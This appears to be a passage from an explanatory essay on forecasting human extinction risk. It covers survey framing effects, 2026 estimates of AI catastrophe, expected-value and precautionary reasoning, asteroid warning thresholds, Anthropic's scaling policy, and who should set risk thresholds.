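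The questions due in 2030 are somewhat more relevant to extinction. In one, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but it would not show whether such AI is likely to kill everyone.

### Percentages and odds

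All these comparisons assume that people who write "1%" mean something close to one in a hundred. The public survey that accompanied the tournament gives reason to doubt this. College graduates' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered in odds instead of percentages. Their median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

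The 5% and 2% had seemed reasonable because they lay between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. Karger said the researchers first thought they could have saved themselves the trouble and asked random people on the internet. The second set of answers removed that impression, but those answers are not obviously better. They put the chance of extinction from every cause at one in 15 million, about 650 times lower than the figure that both superforecasters and experts gave for natural causes alone.

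In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. They may have been poor at judging small probabilities, or used the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely". Either way, their answers depended at least as much on the list as on their beliefs about extinction.

The researchers had changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so nobody knows which mattered more. In the comments on the announcement, one reader argued that odds alone would lower the estimates, while another expected the examples to have most of the effect. A survey could separate the two effects by giving some people examples of rare events in percentages ("0.0003%" for being killed by lightning) and others examples of common events in odds ("1 in 6" for a roll of a die).

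More importantly, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts by the time of Karger's interview in 2024. An institute employee expected a smaller effect, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. People who know a subject well may still give probabilities that don't mean what they seem to. For example, Karger mentions that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes extinction at about 15%.

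Researchers can test which format works best for rare events with known frequencies. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that about one in 300,000 die from lightning, Rodriguez changed the answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. One good guess proves little, and Karger's colleagues are running a large experiment on the same idea. But the best format for bee stings may not be the best for extinction, which has no known frequency.

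### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years, as *Introducing LEAP* describes. Its newest results on catastrophe are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In another recent survey, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave their views before a conference. Individuals also continue to publish estimates. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic.

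| Who answered | When | Event | Cause | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Any | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| AI experts on the panel | May to June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI, if it improves slowly until 2030 | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| AI experts on the panel | May to June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI, if it improves rapidly until 2030 | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
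| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | AI | Within ten years | Above 10% |

Only Hubinger's estimate is for extinction alone. Some conference attendees distinguished between extinction and disempowerment, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The attendees had already decided to work on these dangers, so their median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

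The panel's figures would also be lower if they covered only extinction. In 2022 the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe caused by AI. At the same ratio, the panel's 2026 figures would correspond to extinction risks of about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. These are rough conversions, and the panel's members might reject them.

The 30 AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 12%, while the panel put it at 10% even if progress was rapid. This does not show that AI experts have become less worried, because the two groups were largely different people. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with extinction, and the movement's influence on who took part may account for the whole difference.

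Changes in the same people's answers are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. Both groups now expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. If AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters on this panel are no longer the group that expects slower progress. A larger effect on society need not mean a higher risk of extinction, however.

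Some of the panel's other forecasts are about events that people could survive and check. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an incident happens, both groups think it is as likely to come before 2035 as after.

Hubinger's estimate is far higher per year than most of these figures. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38% for AI by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.005% a year, over 200 times less. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so the estimate depends mainly on systems that nobody has built yet. Humanity's survival to 2036 would hardly count against it.

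## Deciding when the outcome can teach nothing

Governments have to decide what to do about extinction risk without knowing whose estimate of it is right. For most other dangers, they can rely on trial and error. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules, which makes later flights safer.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), argued that trial and error can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. People have to anticipate new dangers and pay for precautions before anything has gone wrong. He added that our institutions and habits developed in response to disasters that humanity survived, such as epidemics and world wars, so we can't assume they will work against extinction risks. Each country also has a reason to leave the cost to others, since everyone benefits from a lower risk whoever pays.

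It is hard to check whether anyone has the foresight this requires. In the same paper, Bostrom tentatively ranked the sudden ways intelligent life on Earth might die out, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligent AI. In 2020, Toby Ord considered AI the largest risk. Forecasters could see which technologies had advanced since Bostrom's paper, but no outcome had shown either ranking to be right.

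### How likely and how bad

Bostrom describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Extinction has the largest possible scope for humans, but that is no reason to think it likely, and a low probability would not make it any less bad.

Bostrom's example of a human-made existential risk is the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Some people had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. We now know that this was physically impossible, but he still counts it as a risk because the people involved had to decide using what they knew then. A decision can therefore be reckless even if nothing goes wrong, as when someone drives home drunk and arrives safely. This means we can judge a decision before we know its outcome.

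### Whether extinction would harm anyone

Some philosophers would question how bad extinction is. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, roughly as follows:

1. Something can be bad for a person only if she experiences it.
2. A dead person experiences nothing.
3. So being dead is not bad for anyone.

If this is right, being extinct is not bad for anyone either. The argument leaves out the process of going extinct, which could be terrifying and painful for billions of people. The argument's first premise is a little like verificationism, applied to harm instead of meaning.

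The philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected that premise in his 1970 essay *Death*. He pointed out that a man whose friends betray him is worse off even if he never finds out. An intelligent adult reduced by a brain injury to the mental state of a contented infant is also worse off, even though he doesn't mind. Nagel thought death harms people in a similar way, by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had.

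Both arguments apply to a sudden extinction. Epicurus's argument implies that killing someone painlessly in her sleep doesn't harm her, which few people accept. Nagel's reply seems stronger, and it applies to each of the eight billion people who would lose the rest of their lives.

Nagel's account doesn't apply to people who would never be born. He denied that failing to be born is a misfortune, because there is nobody whose misfortune it would be. If humanity died out slowly through low birth rates, nobody's life would have to be cut short, so his account gives no reason to regret the extinction itself. People who do regret it need another reason, such as the value of the happy lives that would have followed, but philosophers disagree about that. *Democratising Risk* notes that Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because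 it would prevent future births.

### Expected value

A government can avoid much of this dispute by counting only people who are alive now. Suppose it estimates that some technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction this century, and that a $100 billion safety programme would remove a tenth of that risk. The programme then lowers the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point, or one chance in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, this is worth

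8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives.

The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. If the government values a life at $1 million, the programme is worth $800 billion, eight times its cost.

The programme has a one in 10,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The survivors would probably never learn whether the programme had saved them. Someone who accepts expected value must consider this as good as saving 800,000 people for certain, even though no outcome involves saving exactly that number.

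The strongest objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous benefits can outweigh everything else. This isn't a serious problem when the government counts only living people, because lowering the risk by one in 8 billion is then worth just one life. But *Democratising Risk* quotes a calculation in which Bostrom gives a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by only 10⁻²⁰ would then be worth

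10⁵⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² expected lives.

(Bostrom's own answer of 10²⁰ was lower, but still over ten billion times the present population.) A government that reasoned like this would give up the $100 billion programme, and all its hospitals, for any scheme with a slightly better chance of protecting those future people. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal a vast number of happy days for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise enough days to make the trade look worthwhile.

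*Democratising Risk* suggests ignoring risks that fall below some threshold of plausibility. This would stop the mugger, but it could also lead people to ignore a real danger. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore 1,000 separate hazards that each carried a risk of one in two million, even though their combined risk would be about 0.05%.

### Precaution

A government could instead adopt a precautionary rule, which doesn't require an exact probability. Under the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is sensible, but the government still has to estimate the risk to find out whether the $100 billion programme is cost-effective.

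Under a stricter version, nobody may do anything that could cause extinction until they have shown that it won't. The government would then fund the programme whether the risk was 0.1% or one in a billion, and would probably ban the technology as well.

Precautions can carry catastrophic risks of their own. One proposal for limiting global warming is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a solar flare then disabled the spraying system for a long period, the warming it had prevented would arrive very quickly. Bostrom has proposed worldwide surveillance to stop people from misusing dangerous inventions, and *Democratising Risk* warns that a dictator could take over such a system. It also describes how the United States responded to the threat of nuclear war by giving the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons.

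Suppose the $100 billion programme lowers the risk from the technology by 0.01 percentage points but adds a 0.02-point risk of a war that kills everyone. Under the strict rule, the government may neither allow the technology nor adopt the programme, even if those are its only options. Using expected value, it can compare the two, and the programme would increase expected deaths by 800,000 overall.

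### Ranges of probability

Now suppose the programme adds no risks, but the government can justify only a range for the probability of the original danger, from 0.001% to 1%.

| Risk without the programme | Expected lives saved | Value at $1 million a life | Worth $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 8,000 | $8 billion | No |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | $800 billion | Yes |
| 1% | 8 million | $8 trillion | Yes |

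One rule is to prefer an option only if it is better at every probability in the range. The programme fails this test in the top row, and doing nothing fails it in the other two rows. The rule therefore leaves the government undecided, and an undecided government usually does nothing, even though nobody has shown that the programme is the worse choice.

Another rule is to choose the option whose worst case is less bad. For both options, the worst case is a 1% risk. Doing nothing would then mean 80 million expected deaths, and the programme would reduce this to 72 million for $100 billion, so the government should fund it. This rule avoids indecision, but it depends only on the top of the risk range, and experience may never show that this estimate was too high. If someone persuaded the government to raise that estimate to 10%, the rule would justify spending up to $80 trillion. Dupuy's advice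 to treat the catastrophe as certain would raise that limit further.

Expected value seems the best of these rules for a programme like this one, provided the government subtracts any risks the programme adds and checks whether a different estimate would change the decision. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* similarly favours policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Expected value is much less trustworthy when the case for acting depends on a probability too small to tell from zero.

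### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

A government that can't yet decide whether to act can settle now what evidence would make it act. Conditional trees can help it find suitable warning signs, and it can then decide what it would do if each one appeared. People often explain away a warning once acting on it has become difficult, but this is harder to do if they have already agreed in public what the warning would mean.

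They can also test the actions. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid that threatened nobody, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The test confirmed one of the steps, changing an asteroid's orbit by hitting it, but didn't show that anyone could stop an asteroid big enough to cause extinction.

Space agencies have a scheme of this kind for asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks them, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) plans how to deflect them. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out when each should act:

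| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments and the public | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Start planning on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Start planning a space mission | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The 1% threshold is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. The 20-metre limit reflects the surprising damage that an asteroid about 18 metres across did to the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013.

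Astronomers first reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, three centres that independently calculate orbits agreed that its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations of a 1.3% chance, according to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) notes that this was the network's first warning.

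IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that the network also decided beforehand to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, or an all-clear if it fell below 1%. Further observations soon ruled out an impact with the Earth but left a 4% chance of one with the Moon. In February 2026 astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule that out too.

The asteroid will miss, but that doesn't make the warning a mistake. If the calculations are sound, about 99 out of 100 warnings at 1.3% should be followed by a miss. But the response was less automatic than the table suggests. The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, so it might have been too small for a space mission under the rules, and SMPAG decided it was too early to act and kept watching.

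An asteroid of that size could have caused serious blast damage but not extinction. The scheme's rules also cover much larger asteroids, which is an advantage because agencies can learn from trial and error on small ones.

### A similar scheme for AI

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic adopted a policy built on the same idea. It would introduce stricter safeguards if its models reached certain capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. It also implied that it would pause if it couldn't introduce those safeguards in time.

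Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results in February. The policy had pushed the company to develop better filters for dangerous content, and in May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the original announcement.

The thresholds were much harder to apply than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company then supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company introduced the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and competitors to do the same.

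The February revision dropped the implied promise to pause. The company's main reason, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that less careful developers might take the lead if it stopped alone. The old policy had also given it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be very expensive. Williams and Freund worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still came to see the revision more favourably, partly because the company must now publish regular reports on overall risk, though it largely assesses itself.

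One of the revised thresholds is an AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold and METR's estimate use different baseline periods, so even a numerical threshold needs some interpretation.

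Anthropic has since postponed training its next major model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted this (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, 2026). The delay may well make the model safer, but outsiders can't count on the company to choose to delay again.

This approach works better for asteroids because telescope observations can show within weeks whether one is still a threat, and the astronomers who calculate its orbit don't lose money by announcing a high probability of impact.

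### Who chooses the numbers

Astronomers can calculate that an asteroid has a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth, but whether 1% is the right threshold for warning people depends on how people weigh a false alarm against a late warning.

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a small, unrepresentative group has too much influence over judgements about extinction. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp think the field's estimates can make personal values look like objective findings. Bostrom, for instance, called even the worst disasters so far "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" in his 2002 paper. Someone who sees the world wars that way will give little priority to catastrophes that humanity would survive.

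Cremer and Kemp want citizens to debate these questions in assemblies and approve any major policies. They expect ordinary voters to reject extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects. They also cite research in which diverse groups solved problems better than groups whose members were more able but more alike.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, offer an argument that would answer part of this objection. They agree that democratic governments shouldn't impose extreme costs on people today for the sake of future generations. But they argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if only the present generation matters. Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, they put the chance that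 at least one of these kills five billion people or more in the next century at

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Spread evenly, that risk is about 1.85% per decade. If such a catastrophe would kill five people in nine, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

This answers the worry about values, since nearly everyone wants to avoid being killed, but not the worry about estimates, because the calculation relies on Ord's estimates. Even if his figures were ten times too high, the danger would still be about as great as that from cars, which governments already spend heavily to reduce. But if they were 1,000 times too high, the argument would be much weaker.

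Public debate may not produce better estimates. In the research on diverse groups that Cremer and Kemp cite, everyone could recognise a better solution once somebody had found it, which isn't true of a probability of extinction. People's estimates can also depend heavily on how a question is worded, as the college graduates' answers showed. A citizens' assembly might do better after weeks of discussion, but it couldn't check its answer against an outcome.

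Citizens could instead choose the threshold and leave specialists to judge whether the risk exceeds it. An assembly might decide that a 1% risk of extinction by 2100 would justify delaying a technology. Astronomers could tell the assembly whether the risk from an asteroid exceeded such a threshold. For AI, the median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts in 2022 fell on opposite sides of 1%, so the assembly would still have to decide whom to believe.
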